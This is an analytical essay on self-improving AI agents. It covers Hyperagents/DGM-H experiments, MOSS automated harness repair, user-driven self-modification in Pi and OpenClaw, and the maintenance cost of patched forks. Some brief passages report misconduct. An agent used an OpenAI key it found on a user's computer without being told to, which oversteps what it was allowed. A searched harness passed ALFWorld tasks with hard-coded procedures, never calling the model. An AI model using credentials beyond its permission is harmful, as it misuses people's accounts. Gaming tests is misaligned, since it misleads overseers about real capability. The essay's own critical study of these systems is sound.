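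The edits changed both text and code. For paper review, an early version used the instruction to be "rigorous and critical", which proved unreliable. Later versions had the model list a paper's weaknesses against a checklist and then apply a decision rule. For the robot, the most useful edit listed the variables that exist in the simulator, because earlier reward functions had kept failing when they used variables that didn't. DGM-H's final agents nearly always produced rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-customized DGM often produced rewards that only made it stand tall.

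Both ablations, the versions with one part removed, did significantly worse than the full system in both jobs. The researchers conclude that DGM-H needs both an archive and a meta agent that can improve. But the zeros on paper review weaken this conclusion. In most runs, the seed's meta agent failed to repair the output format in 100 iterations, and an agent that failed the first small test in either job did not get a full evaluation in either. A formatting fault in paper review could thus hold back the search for better robot rewards. The ablation shows that an evolving meta agent can fix a fault that a one-line meta agent usually cannot, but it doesn't show that an evolving meta agent beats a competent fixed one.

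The hand-customized DGM is a fairer comparison, since people rewrote its diagnosis prompt to suit each job. DGM-H had the higher median in both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs per method, a moderate advantage could easily go undetected. DGM-H can apparently replace the work of customizing the improver by hand, which is useful, but the experiment does not show that it does this better than people do.

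### Testing the improver by itself

A high score for the final task agent does not reveal how good the meta agent is. The researchers therefore define improvement@k, or imp@k, which measures how much a meta agent can raise a task agent's score by generating *k* new versions:

imp@k = test score of the best generated agent − test score of the starting agent

The meta agent stays fixed throughout, so the measure does not mix its skill at improving task agents with its skill at improving itself. A separate set of validation tasks determines which generated agent counts as best. Suppose a starting agent scores 0.20 on the test tasks, and a meta agent produces three new versions:

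| Version | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Version 2 has the highest validation score, so imp@3 is 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22. Version 3 did better on the test, but test scores are not used to choose the version. The measure treats all gains of the same size alike, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than from 0.0 to 0.1.

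The researchers used imp@50 to test whether a meta agent that had improved on paper review and robot rewards could also help with a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The grades had to match those of human experts on a four-grade scale. From each of five earlier runs, the researchers took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most, with later generations counting for less. A gain of 0.10 over the hyperagent counted as 0.06 for a child and 0.036 for a grandchild.

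They then separated each hyperagent's inherited code changes by the part they affected. This let them move either the meta agent or the task agent alone and use the seed's version of the other.

| Part moved to the new job | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
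| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The transfer result is the best evidence in *Hyperagents* that an agent can improve the way it improves itself. All five transferred meta agents produced a useful grader, while four of the five seed meta agents produced practically nothing. Almost all the benefit transferred with the meta agent, the part that writes the changes. Agents from the hand-customized DGM runs had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task, so the human customization did not carry over.

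The skill may be less general than the size of the effect suggests, for two reasons. First, the seed's task agent also scored 0.0 on grading because of its output format, so a meta agent that had already learned to check for such failures would have a large advantage. With working output, an agent could score at least 0.25 by giving every solution the most common of the four grades. Second, paper review and grading are similar because in both the agent reads a long technical text and assigns it a label. A transfer from robot rewards alone to grading, starting from a task agent with working output, would better test whether the skill is general.

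### What the meta agents built

The seed's meta agent had no record of its own past work beyond the files of test results. During the runs, meta agents wrote code to summarize those files and put the summary into their own instructions. They also built a performance tracker, which saves each version's score and subtracts the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five. A positive difference means recent changes are helping.

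Another addition was a memory file for conclusions and plans. According to the notes from one run, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced at 61%. Version 66 had fallen to 52% and was accepting 94% of papers. The meta agent attributed this to an over-correction in the previous version and rewrote the reviewing prompt to reject borderline papers by default. Other meta agents added a warning for when one answer dominates the predictions, or instructions to attempt large changes early and only safe repairs near the end of the budget.

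Nobody had asked for these features, but they are ordinary engineering practice, and a programmer could have added them all to the seed within a day. After reading the code, the researchers attributed the transfer gains to these features, but they did not test this by removing them one at a time.

Bhutani and colleagues provide some indirect support. They gave DGM-H a shared memory of which changes had helped or hurt, and a separate model that looks for neglected kinds of change. On the paper-review task, with the same number of proposed edits per round, validation accuracy was 0.83 with these additions and 0.72 without. So a record of past attempts seems to help an improver. But people designed this record, and it worked better than what the meta agents had built for themselves.

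Much of what the agents changed was text, even when it was stored in a Python file. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a security study that ran the released system and found an accidental answer-key leak in it, describes the system's self-improvement as updating directives rather than writing code. That description is too broad, since the tracker and memory tool are code. But the published edits for paper review and grading are mostly longer and more precise prompts, so the results are only partly evidence about agents rewriting their own code.

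### Do the gains build on each other?

Progress could accelerate if better improvers make still better ones. To test this, the researchers continued DGM-H on olympiad grading for 200 iterations, this time letting the meta agent keep changing. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for runs that began with the seed. The difference was not significant.

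*Hyperagents* presents this as a sign that improvements can accumulate, but the results fit a head start better than compounding. The transferred meta agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations while frozen. Runs four times as long, with meta agents free to improve, finished only 0.01 higher, and the seed nearly caught up. Scores on this benchmark may be hard to raise much further, since a grader designed by people scores 0.670 on the same test. Starting from that grader, DGM-H reached 0.700, and on the full benchmark it raised accuracy from 0.561 to 0.601. That is a useful gain over good human work, but it comes from a single selected agent.

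A side experiment let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, they reinvented several standard search methods within a few iterations. The average score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rule the agents wrote, and 0.532 with the handmade rule. None of the differences was significant.

The researchers say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. All their results come from fixed sets of tasks with frozen models, and improvement leveled off within a few hundred iterations. They also measured progress per iteration, although evolved agents can use more model calls in each iteration.

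*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a stricter criterion for recursive self-improvement. A system shows "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build is better at the next round of improvement, either needing less effort for a similar step or getting further on the same budget. Recursive self-improvement requires these gains to continue through a sequence of systems, each helping to build the next. The transfer experiment shows one such step, from the seed's meta agent to an evolved one. To show a sequence, researchers would have to take meta agents from several points in one run, give them all the same starting agent and budget, and find that each later one does better.

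An agent could progress rapidly for several rounds even as its gains shrank, so speed alone would not show whether its improvements amplify each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a number that compares the strength of the feedback from each improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify each other if this number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. As a simple illustration, if each gain led to another 0.8 times as large, a first gain of 10 points would lead to 8, then 6.4, and the total would never exceed 50.

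### Evolving and fixed improvers compared

Later experiments suggest that improving the improver helps, but usually less than the paper-review result implies. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the Hyperagents method on six games, letting it revise the agent after each new game task. The method often raised scores on new instances of the same game. But none of the 345 changes it kept across the six games altered the improver, although the agents were free to edit it. Agents in the original experiments did edit theirs.

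Xu and colleagues then applied the method to an existing harness, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. Between 20.5% and 45.2% of the retained changes were now to the improver. In a combat game, the original harness scored 0.751, the version with a fixed improver 1.207, and the version with an evolving improver 1.326. The ordinary Hyperagents method, which had kept no changes to its improver, scored 1.433 on the same game. It started from a different harness, so the scores are not directly comparable, but it did show that a method can score well without changing its improver.

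The next table shows what percentage of its full gain each system achieved when the original improver made every edit. A low percentage means that much of the gain depended on improving the improver.

| System and test | Share of the gain with a fixed improver |
|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | 63% |
| DGM, Polyglot | 58% |
| DGM-H, paper review | 0% |
| DGM-H, robot reward design | 49% |
| DeepSeek Harness, combat game | 79% |

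Paper review, the test with the formatting trap, is the exception. In *SelfSearch* (2026), another system for self-improving coding agents, keeping the improver fixed lowered mean success on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another. Even a large difference would show only that some later improver was better than the first, not that improvers kept getting better.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) proposes a more direct check, the "ignition test", in which a discovered agent takes over the search only if it runs the search better than the agent that produced it. The AIDE² trial described earlier was such a test. Its result was inconclusive, though the discovered agent was not obviously worse at running the search.

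People have found it fairly easy to improve on DGM-H, so an agent that improves the way it improves itself evidently still leaves large gains for human designers to find. The additions by Bhutani and colleagues raised its Polyglot score from 0.28 to 0.34 with the same model doing the tasks. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a component that predicts the effect of a change before the system spends compute testing it. The system can also revise this component. The new version outperformed the original in all four domains, including when both had the same token budget.

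Extra computation could explain part of the gains in all these systems. An evolved agent may score higher because it makes more attempts or longer checks on each task. This effect is called test-time scaling, and a user could get the same benefit without self-modification. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gains from evolved harnesses into overfitting, test-time scaling and a remainder that might generalize, and finds that either overfitting or test-time scaling explains a large share in many settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues for comparing harness evolution with test-time scaling on equal budgets. *Dalek* (2026) reports that where researchers have done so, evolution did not consistently outperform test-time scaling, and its gains carried over to held-out tasks only to a limited extent.

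## Can a deployed agent close a feature gap faster than its vendor?

The experiments so far measured benchmark scores over many rounds of editing. Someone who uses an agent every day may want a smaller change, such as a compact screen layout or support for another chat service. Self-modification appeals to this user because it could avoid a long wait for the vendor to make the change.

A user who wants a missing feature from the vendor has to report the gap, then wait for the vendor's staff to notice the report, rank it against others, build the feature and release it. The staff have limited time, so they never get to many requests. An agent that has its own source code can start as soon as the user describes the problem, and it has no other users' requests to handle.

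This argument assumes that the user has the source code. OpenAI and Google publish the code of Codex and Gemini CLI, but Claude Code's public repository contains only issue reports (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*). A Claude Code user's agent can therefore extend the product only in ways that Anthropic supports.

### Where the time goes

A visually impaired user who needs very large fonts asked the OpenCode project for a compact layout because text at the top of the screen shrank the scrolling area. That request is real, but the lead times below are invented for a request of this kind. We assume that the vendor's engineers use the same coding agent as the user, so writing the change takes both equally long.

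| Step | Through the vendor (invented) | The user's agent edits its own code (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 2 days | None |
| Rank it against other requests | 20 days | None |
| Write the change | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Review and test it | 1 day | 1 hour |
| Release and install it | 2 days | 5 minutes |
| Total | About 25 days | About 1.5 hours |

In this example, nearly all of the vendor's 25 days are spent waiting, so a faster programmer would hardly shorten them. If the layout saves the user 10 minutes per working day, and describing and checking a private change takes an hour of the user's time, the change saves time overall only if the vendor would need more than six working days. Maintaining the changed code would raise that threshold. If the vendor would never build the feature, the user keeps the benefit for as long as the private version works.

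Real requests do stall. In *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, Haque (2026) collected public reports, filed up to June 15, 2026, of problems that affect blind, low-vision and color-blind programmers. The third column below is Haque's closure rate multiplied by the share of closed reports labeled "completed".

| Tool | Reports | Closed as completed, share of all reports | Reports with a maintainer's comment |
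|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 263 | 10% | 4.2% |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | 122 | 57% | 66.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 71 | 23% | 2.8% |
| OpenCode | 57 | 49% | 19.3% |

Claude Code's overall closure rate was 87.5%, far above 10%, but automated accounts closed most of those reports, after a median of 29.4 days. Haque warns that a "completed" label does not prove that anyone fixed the problem, and a vendor may fix something without using the label. Still, the figures make it plausible that many of these users waited and got nothing.

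### Faults that a prompt cannot reach

A missing feature is one reason to edit the harness, but Cai and colleagues are more concerned with recurring faults. They argue that changing prompts, skills and memory can affect only what the model does with the text it receives, while some faults are in decisions the harness makes without the model.

Suppose the harness delivers a Slack message to the wrong conversation. The model in the right conversation never receives it, so no instruction can make the model reply. Or suppose a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a set moment, is meant to check each command before the command runs but fires afterward. A prompt cannot change that order. If two skills write to a session's stored state at the same moment and corrupt it, a prompt might tell the model to look out for damaged records, but the harness would keep damaging them.

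The argument is sound for faults like these. Cai and colleagues expect them to make up a growing share of failures as harnesses get more complex, but they do not count how often these faults occur.

### From failure to fix on OpenClaw

MOSS collects evidence of failures in two ways. A scheduled scan looks through recent conversations for weak answers, and users can flag an answer they dislike. MOSS groups the excerpts into batches, by default of up to eight, and a repair aims to fix one batch. It has seven stages, and MOSS calls an outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, for each:

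1. **Locate:** read the failed conversations and the harness code, and write a diagnosis without proposing a fix.
2. **Plan:** identify the root cause and specify which files to change.
3. **Plan-Review:** approve the plan or send it back.
4. **Implement:** write the change.
5. **Code-Review:** compare the change with the plan, and approve it or send it back.
6. **Task-Evaluate:** grade the new answers on four to seven points per task, from "missing" to "strong".
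7. **Verdict:** declare the batch fixed, ask for another round, or conclude that the model or the harness design makes a fix impossible.

Between the fifth and sixth stages, MOSS builds the changed assistant and has it attempt the failed tasks several times in isolated containers. Some faults, such as two processes interfering with each other, appear only when the program runs. If the verdict is favorable, MOSS asks the user for permission to install the new version.

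Cai and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, with DeepSeek V3.2 as its model. They used four benchmark tasks (two tasks, each in Chinese and English) instead of real users' complaints, so they could measure the same tasks before and after. In one, the assistant checks which urgent support tickets broke a service agreement. In the other, it traces why restocking jobs are failing, through a scheduler, the connections between services, and inventory records. On the ticket task, the assistant at first covered only some of the tickets, called the data on others incomplete, and occasionally attached the wrong customer's name.

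The diagnosis had two parts. OpenClaw's harness adds explanatory notes to the results of certain tools, but the assistant often fetched its data through a general-purpose command that had no such notes. It also bundled several lookups into one command, which merged the results and made it hard to tell which belonged to which ticket. The 177-line repair addressed both parts by adding a hint and blocking the bundled commands. It changed two existing files and added a third to test them.

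| Task | Before | After one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Service agreement, Chinese | 0.3273 | 0.5330 |
| Service agreement, English | 0.2527 | 0.5453 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.2213 | 0.4567 |
| Restocking, English | 0.2090 | 0.9049 |
| Mean | 0.2526 | 0.6100 |

All four scores rose, but only the English restocking task reached the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75. The Chinese version of that task scored half as much with the same repair. Each score is the mean of just three attempts, so part of that difference could be luck.

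The same four tasks supplied both the failures and the final scores, so the experiment cannot show how much the repair helps with other work. This is a serious gap because, in the 21 settings where an evolved harness made a significant gain on its search tasks, *Harness-Delta Attribution* attributes an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting and 14% to extra computation. The MOSS repair could well help elsewhere, though, because it targets a general habit of bundling commands and contains no facts about particular tickets.

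The test also covered only one cycle, so it doesn't show what happens when repairs accumulate. Approval was automatic, but a comparison with a vendor's lead time should also include the minutes or days a real user takes to review and approve 177 lines.

Another weakness is that Cai and colleagues did not try a text-only repair. They could have added an instruction to a skill file to look up one item per command. This might have worked, because the fault lay partly in the commands the model chose, not in a misrouted message or a hook in the wrong order. The case shows that an automated pipeline can find and make a useful change in a large harness, but it does not show that only a code change would have helped.

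### Does "more general" also mean "better"?

Cai and colleagues claim four advantages for code over text, two of which are nearly the same. The first is that programming languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation, so code can describe any possible harness. The second is that code edits are a strict superset of text edits, because code can insert any prompt that a person or agent might write, while a prompt cannot rewrite the code. Both claims are correct, but they are about which edits are possible. A user needs the agent to find a good edit, and a larger set of possible edits also contains more bad ones.

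Their third claim is that code takes effect deterministically, which is the advantage over skill files that Zhou and colleagues pointed out. In *Pi*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes wanting his agent to install Python packages with uv instead of the usual pip. He gave it a skill that "hopefully" has this effect, then added code that redirects pip calls to uv. But not every code edit guarantees the intended behavior. Half of the MOSS repair is code that inserts a hint, which works only if the model follows it.

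The fourth claim is that a written rule loses its effect as a conversation grows and more text competes for the model's attention, but code does not. This is plausible, since a check in the harness does not depend on the model's attention. However, the MOSS test was too short to measure the difference over weeks of use, and the vendor's next update may break the code.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Meta-Harness, which searches over harness code, and SkillOpt, which edits only a skill document, ran on some of the same models and benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the edits for both. The numbers in parentheses, calculated from the published percentages, are the part of each gain not explained by detected overfitting or extra computation.

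| Benchmark and model | Gain from code search, in points | Gain from text edits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), Qwen3.5-4B | 60.0 (4) | 46.2 (26) |
| LiveMath (mathematics), Qwen3.5-4B | 51.4 (6) | 45.7 (5) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-4B | 27.1 (15) | 10.4 (10) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B | 8.3 (8) | 0 (0) |

Code search always gained more than text search on the tasks used in the search. In the part of the gain that might carry over to new tasks, text did much better on ALFWorld, the two were level on mathematics, and code led on SWE-bench. Even on SWE-bench, the code that Meta-Harness produced for the 27-billion-weight model did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks. The two systems differ in more than what they edit, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to expect code to win in general.

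In one ALFWorld run, the search expanded a harness from 66 lines to 503, and the new harness scored 100% on the search tasks without ever calling the model. It used a list of where objects are usually found and a fixed procedure for each kind of task. The run illustrates the risk of a more general medium such as code, since a skill document could have held the same facts but could not have replaced the model.

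Agents also struggle to judge their own edits. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports that strong models prompted to edit a harness make reasonable-looking changes, but they cannot tell whether the changes help without running the agent again, and results sometimes get worse. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, GPT-5.4 revised its harness without access to any tests, and its score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Picking the best of several attempts with the original harness raised the score to 79.2%. A user's deployed agent will often lack tests too, since few people write them for their own complaints.

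*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports better results, with evolved harnesses for two small models raising scores on held-out tasks by 0.133 and 0.119, at least close to the gains on the development tasks. Sometimes written instructions are enough, without a code change. In a case from *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on a data-processing task because it left out one filter, and a skill file that listed the steps raised the score to 1.0. It seems sensible to try text first when the mistake comes from the model, and to edit code when it comes from the harness or when the rule must hold every time.

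### Agents that users extend by asking

Some programmers already close feature gaps this way. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Mario Zechner (2025) explains why he wrote a harness called Pi. He had preferred Claude Code, but he found that its system prompt and tools changed with every release, which broke his workflow. Part of his complaint was that the vendor shipped too much, including many features he didn't need.

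Pi gives the model four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands. Its instructions and tool descriptions total less than 1,000 tokens (word fragments). They include the location of Pi's documentation, for the model to read when a user asks about features or customization. Zechner deliberately left out a planning mode, to-do lists, helper agents and permission prompts. The project's home page, *There are many agent harnesses but this one is yours*, advises users who want a missing feature to ask Pi to build it, type a reload command and carry on.

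According to Ronacher, Pi loads extensions, which are separate code files, alongside its small core. The agent writes an extension, reloads it, tests it, and repeats this until it works, within one session. Sessions can branch, so he can repair a broken tool on a side branch and then return to the main conversation without filling it with details of the repair. His agent has built a to-do manager, a code-review command, a list of the files changed in a session, and an input box that gathers its questions to him. Ronacher wrote none of this code himself. When he likes someone else's extension, he may point his agent to it and ask for a modified version.

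Most of these additions don't change Pi's core, so they are a mild form of self-modification. Extensions can still change the agent's behavior substantially, as the redirected pip commands show.

OpenClaw, which uses Pi's components, went further by letting users tell the agent what they disliked and having it change its own software. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that for a long time people could install the assistant only by downloading its source code and building it, so every user had the code. He also made sure that the agent had information about its source, its documentation and the model it was running. He had hardly planned for the agent to modify itself, which grew out of his own debugging, when he would ask the agent what error it saw and have it read the source to find the cause.

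The usual way for an OpenClaw agent to adapt is now closer to editing text than to rewriting code. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) found that in version 2026.6.10 the model can write its own memory and startup files, but the developer still controls the code that assembles them into a prompt.

It may be possible to close a feature gap without changing the harness, as another of Steinberger's stories shows. His first prototype could handle text and images, but he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message. The agent worked out the audio format, converted the file, found an OpenAI key on the computer and sent the recording off for transcription. Steinberger got the missing feature at once, but the agent had used a key nobody had told it to use.

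In *Self-Forking Agents*, Chris Eidhof describes a more cautious version that he built on top of Pi. He uses the chat app Telegram to send a request to an agent on a server. The agent makes a separate working copy of its code, changes and checks that copy, and opens a pull request. The running version stays unchanged until someone accepts the pull request. Setting this up took Eidhof a few hours of prompting. The written instructions became much more reliable once he had moved nearly all the code in them into scripts, which fits the MOSS claim about determinism.

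*It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026) describes an experiment in which a change to an agent's code took 56 seconds from start to finish, with no person involved. The agent made two private functions public and wrote 63 lines of tests. A second agent then ran 236 tests, had a model review the change, and merged it into the main version. This was the only change accepted in 17 autonomous rounds, and it gave users no new feature.

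These accounts come from enthusiastic programmers who can specify what they want and recognize when the result is wrong, and none of them kept a systematic record of failures. The accounts are good evidence that such people can get small features in minutes or hours, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Steinberger welcomes the many first-time contributors who send him changes made by their agents, but he calls the changes "prompt requests" because he can tell that the senders have never written software. Zechner notes that many pull requests to Pi are closed or revised because the agents did not fully understand the task. A user who wants the feature in the official version also still has to wait for the vendor.

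### Fast vendors, new models and missing tests

Vendors of coding agents release changes quickly. Of the five open-source harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied, OpenCode had 18 releases per week and Codex had 12.4, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. The median pull request review took under four hours in three of the projects. If the vendor has chosen to build a requested feature, a private patch may therefore save only a day or two.

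The bottleneck is the vendor's choice of which requests to build. OpenCode resolved issues in a median of 0.82 days, but that figure leaves out the 3,965 issues still open, 46% of the 8,621 it received. Some of those were surely duplicates or bad ideas that no vendor should build, but others could easily have come from users with unusual needs. The argument for letting an agent close its own feature gaps is strongest for these users and weak for anyone who wants a widely requested feature.

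Frequent releases also do not guarantee a better agent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 SWE-bench tasks. The success rate stayed around 30.5%, with no significant trend, while average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. Bug-fixing scores leave out much of what users value in a release, such as a new language or a better display. Still, a user who waits for the vendor to add a feature may also get changes that make the agent more expensive to run.

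A second objection is that the next model may make the patch pointless. This is a real possibility when the patch makes up for a weakness in the current model. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a harness evolved for a weaker Qwen model raised that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.4% with the original harness, so switching models would have helped more than editing the harness. The evolved harness still added 9.2 points for Gemini, but that was much less than the 48.8 points it added for Qwen.

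Other experiments mostly agree. *HarnessX* (2026) improved scores on 14 of 15 model-benchmark pairs, and its results suggest that weaker models have more faults that harness edits can fix. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which the strongest models gained less than weaker ones. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the edits that survived testing were specific to one model and one kind of task. Someone who writes a patch to correct a model's habits should expect to discard it soon, as Ronacher does with skills he no longer needs.

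Some patches are still needed when the model improves, because the problems they fix are in the harness. A better model will not enlarge the text on the screen, connect the agent to a company's private database or deliver a misrouted message.

The third objection is that a private patch lacks the vendor's testing. A vendor has a test suite, reviewers, and many users who report problems on different machines. The private patch may have one user and whatever tests the agent wrote. Large codebases add to the risk. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reports that production harnesses have tens of thousands of lines and warns that rewriting whole files without constraints easily introduces errors.

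However, vendor testing is less strict than it sounds. Every concrete example of declining quality that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced in Qwen Code had passed the project's automated checks, which confirmed that the code ran but did not measure how well the agent worked. One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's version with no change in the success rate. A private patch is also easier to get right because it has to work on only one person's computer, and that person can see right away whether the screen has a compact layout. They are much less likely to notice if the patch breaks something it was not supposed to touch.

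No published study appears to have compared self-modification with a vendor's release cycle. Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the vendors' side, and Cai and colleagues measured a repair by an automated pipeline, but the tasks and outcomes differed. A direct comparison could take a random sample of old requests from a project's public tracker, including those the vendor rejected or ignored, and have an agent attempt each one on the code as it stood on the day of the request. Independent reviewers would then check which features worked and what else the changes broke, and researchers would record how much of the user's time each attempt took. For now, the evidence that agents are faster is the length of vendors' queues and the experience of a few skilled users. That is enough to believe the claim for small features that one person wants and can check, but not for repairs to parts of the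 harness that the user cannot see.

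## What does it cost to maintain code the agent has changed?

An agent might write a compact screen layout in half an hour, but the user then has to keep that code working. Bugs turn up, libraries change, and any official update may conflict with the agent's edits. A fair comparison between patching the software privately and waiting for the vendor has to include this upkeep for as long as the patch exists.

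### How upkeep accumulates

James Shore, in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (May 2026), models a team that writes new code in whatever time upkeep leaves free. Each month of coding creates 10 days of upkeep over the next year and 5 days in every year after that. Every month's code adds to the total, so the time for new code keeps shrinking. In this model, upkeep passes half of the team's working time after 31 months. If upkeep takes twice as long, this happens after 10 months, and if it takes half as long, after 68.

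Shore then gives the team a coding agent after three years. Output doubles, and each unit of code takes as much work to maintain as before. But twice as much new code soon needs twice as much upkeep, so the gain disappears 19 months after the agent arrives. After 40 months, the team produces less than it would have without the agent. Both figures come from the labels on Shore's graph, but his description of the graph puts the "less than without the agent" point at month 86, or 50 months after the agent arrives. If the agent's code also takes twice as much work per unit to maintain, the gain lasts about five months. To keep its doubled output, the team has to halve the upkeep per unit of code. Dropping the agent doesn't undo the problem, because the team still has to maintain the extra code.

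Shore bases the model's inputs on estimates he imagines getting from 50 developers, and he says the exact numbers don't matter to his point. His evidence for the general pattern is his experience consulting for startups, many of which slowed down after five to nine years. The model explains why a gain in coding speed can fade, but its month 19 figure isn't reliable enough to plan around.

A user can also delete a private patch to their own agent at any time, which ends its upkeep. A company can rarely do the same with a product's features, because customers depend on them.

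In *Just aim the cannon correctly*, Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, accepts Shore's diagnosis but not what he takes to be its implication, that current AI tools do more harm than good. Duke gives recurring jobs a "difficulty score". Opening a pull request, for example, scores one point for every ten seconds of waiting for tests, five for each extra tool and ten for each manual check. He then uses agents to lower the scores, by trimming dependencies or diagnosing faults in the background. He thinks the damage comes from using agents only to add features. A feature that once took a week now takes an afternoon, so teams stop asking whether they need it, and he has found it hard to talk a coding agent out of building something.

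Shore and Duke disagree less than Duke suggests. Shore says his post isn't meant as an attack on AI, and he grants that a tool could speed up maintenance even if it didn't improve the code. His model counts working days, so an agent that did half of the maintenance would help as much as code that needed half as much maintenance. Duke's warning about additions applies strongly to self-modification, because a user whose agent edits its own harness can add a feature without anyone else's agreement. The MOSS repair, for instance, was almost entirely new code.

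### Drift from the official version

Shore's model leaves out another source of maintenance work for a self-modified agent. The vendor keeps changing the code around the patch, so the patch can stop working even if the user never touches it.

Rajiv Shah, in *Coding Agents and Technical Debt*, counted a year of public activity in four coding agents, using data from July 8, 2026. A fork of the OpenHands app made a year earlier and never updated would lack 2,600 merged pull requests, 866 of them bug fixes. The developer kit underneath the app had merged another 2,036. Shah works for OpenHands and recommends building on products like it, so he has an interest in making forks look hard to maintain, but the counts come from public records and anyone can repeat them. He identified bug fixes by labels and titles, so the app's 33% share is a rough figure. Bug fixes made up about 30% of development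 effort in the five harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined.

The 2,600 figure measures what a user misses by never updating. It is a poor measure of the work needed to update, because version-control software can usually combine changes that don't overlap. That work depends mostly on how many official changes touch the files the agent edited.

At 2,600 changes a year, there are about 217 a month. If 1% of them touch the edited files, the user or the agent has roughly two to reconcile each month. The table shows the results for other percentages, with half an hour allowed for each change that needs reconciling.

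| Assumed share of official changes that touch the edited files | Changes to reconcile per month | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 3% | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 21.7 | 10.8 |

In the earlier invented example, the compact layout saved its user 10 minutes per working day, or about 3.5 hours a month. On these assumptions, the patch saves more time than it takes to maintain as long as fewer than about 3% of official changes touch its files. A patch to one display file could easily stay below that, but a patch to the main loop probably couldn't, since vendors are likely to change that code often. If the user has several patches in different files, their shares add up.

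How often the vendor merges changes matters as much as the percentage that must be reconciled. By Shah's count, Codex merged about 124 pull requests a month in mid-2025 and around 1,000 a month a year later. At 1%, someone maintaining a patch to Codex would have had to reconcile about one change a month at first and about ten a month a year later.

Half an hour may also be far too little. *The Upstream Merge*, an account on a007-ai.pages.dev, describes an eleven-day-old fork of NanoClaw, a personal assistant. In those eleven days the official project had added 47 commits (saved sets of changes), which touched 83 files and added 13,139 lines. After the owner resolved the conflicts, the code compiled and the service started, but the assistant gave partial answers or none. The official version now loaded tools differently and came with only seven, so 13 of the owner's 20 tools had disappeared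 without an error message. The assistant also could no longer find its helper agents. Repairs took three days, and Claude Code did much of the work.

The NanoClaw merge shows why a count of conflicting files can understate the maintenance work. Version-control software detects when two people have changed the same lines, but not when a function still exists and no longer does what the patch needs.

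*AI slop is hard to fork*, a May 2026 post on 00f.net, argues that AI is making this kind of breakage more common. Large rewrites used to take a maintainer days, which limited how often they happened. Now a single prompt can produce one, and everyone with a private change has to adapt to it. After several such rounds, the owner of a fork stops trying to preserve the quality of the original change and just tries to get the program to compile, which lets in bugs and vulnerabilities. The post gives no measurements, but its argument fits the growth in Codex's pull requests. It also means that a vendor's use of AI can make a fork harder to maintain, even as AI helps the user maintain it.

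Merging official changes often should help, because merging gets harder as they pile up, according to GitHub's guide to managing forks, *Being friendly* (2022). But forks that merge often can still lag behind. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,820 actively maintained forks on GitHub and found 414 that had pulled in official changes more than 1,000 times and still took over ten days on average to adopt a change.

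A ten-day delay matters much more for a security fix than for a new menu. Zhu and colleagues examined 153 cases in which one repository in a family of forks had a security-related change that another seemed to lack. They confirmed 83 as potential vulnerabilities for which a fix already existed. Users often can't tell that a fix is missing. When researchers found a serious flaw in a family of Rust libraries for unpacking archives, the most widely used fork had no active maintainer, and the developers of many programs that relied on it had never been told.

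Missing an update isn't always a loss, as Qwen Code's rising token use showed. Qwen Code is a fork of Google's Gemini CLI, so a fork of a coding agent can survive if a company pays a team to develop it. A single user could skip most releases and copy over only the security fixes, but Shah points out that finding them means reading more than a dozen pull requests a day.

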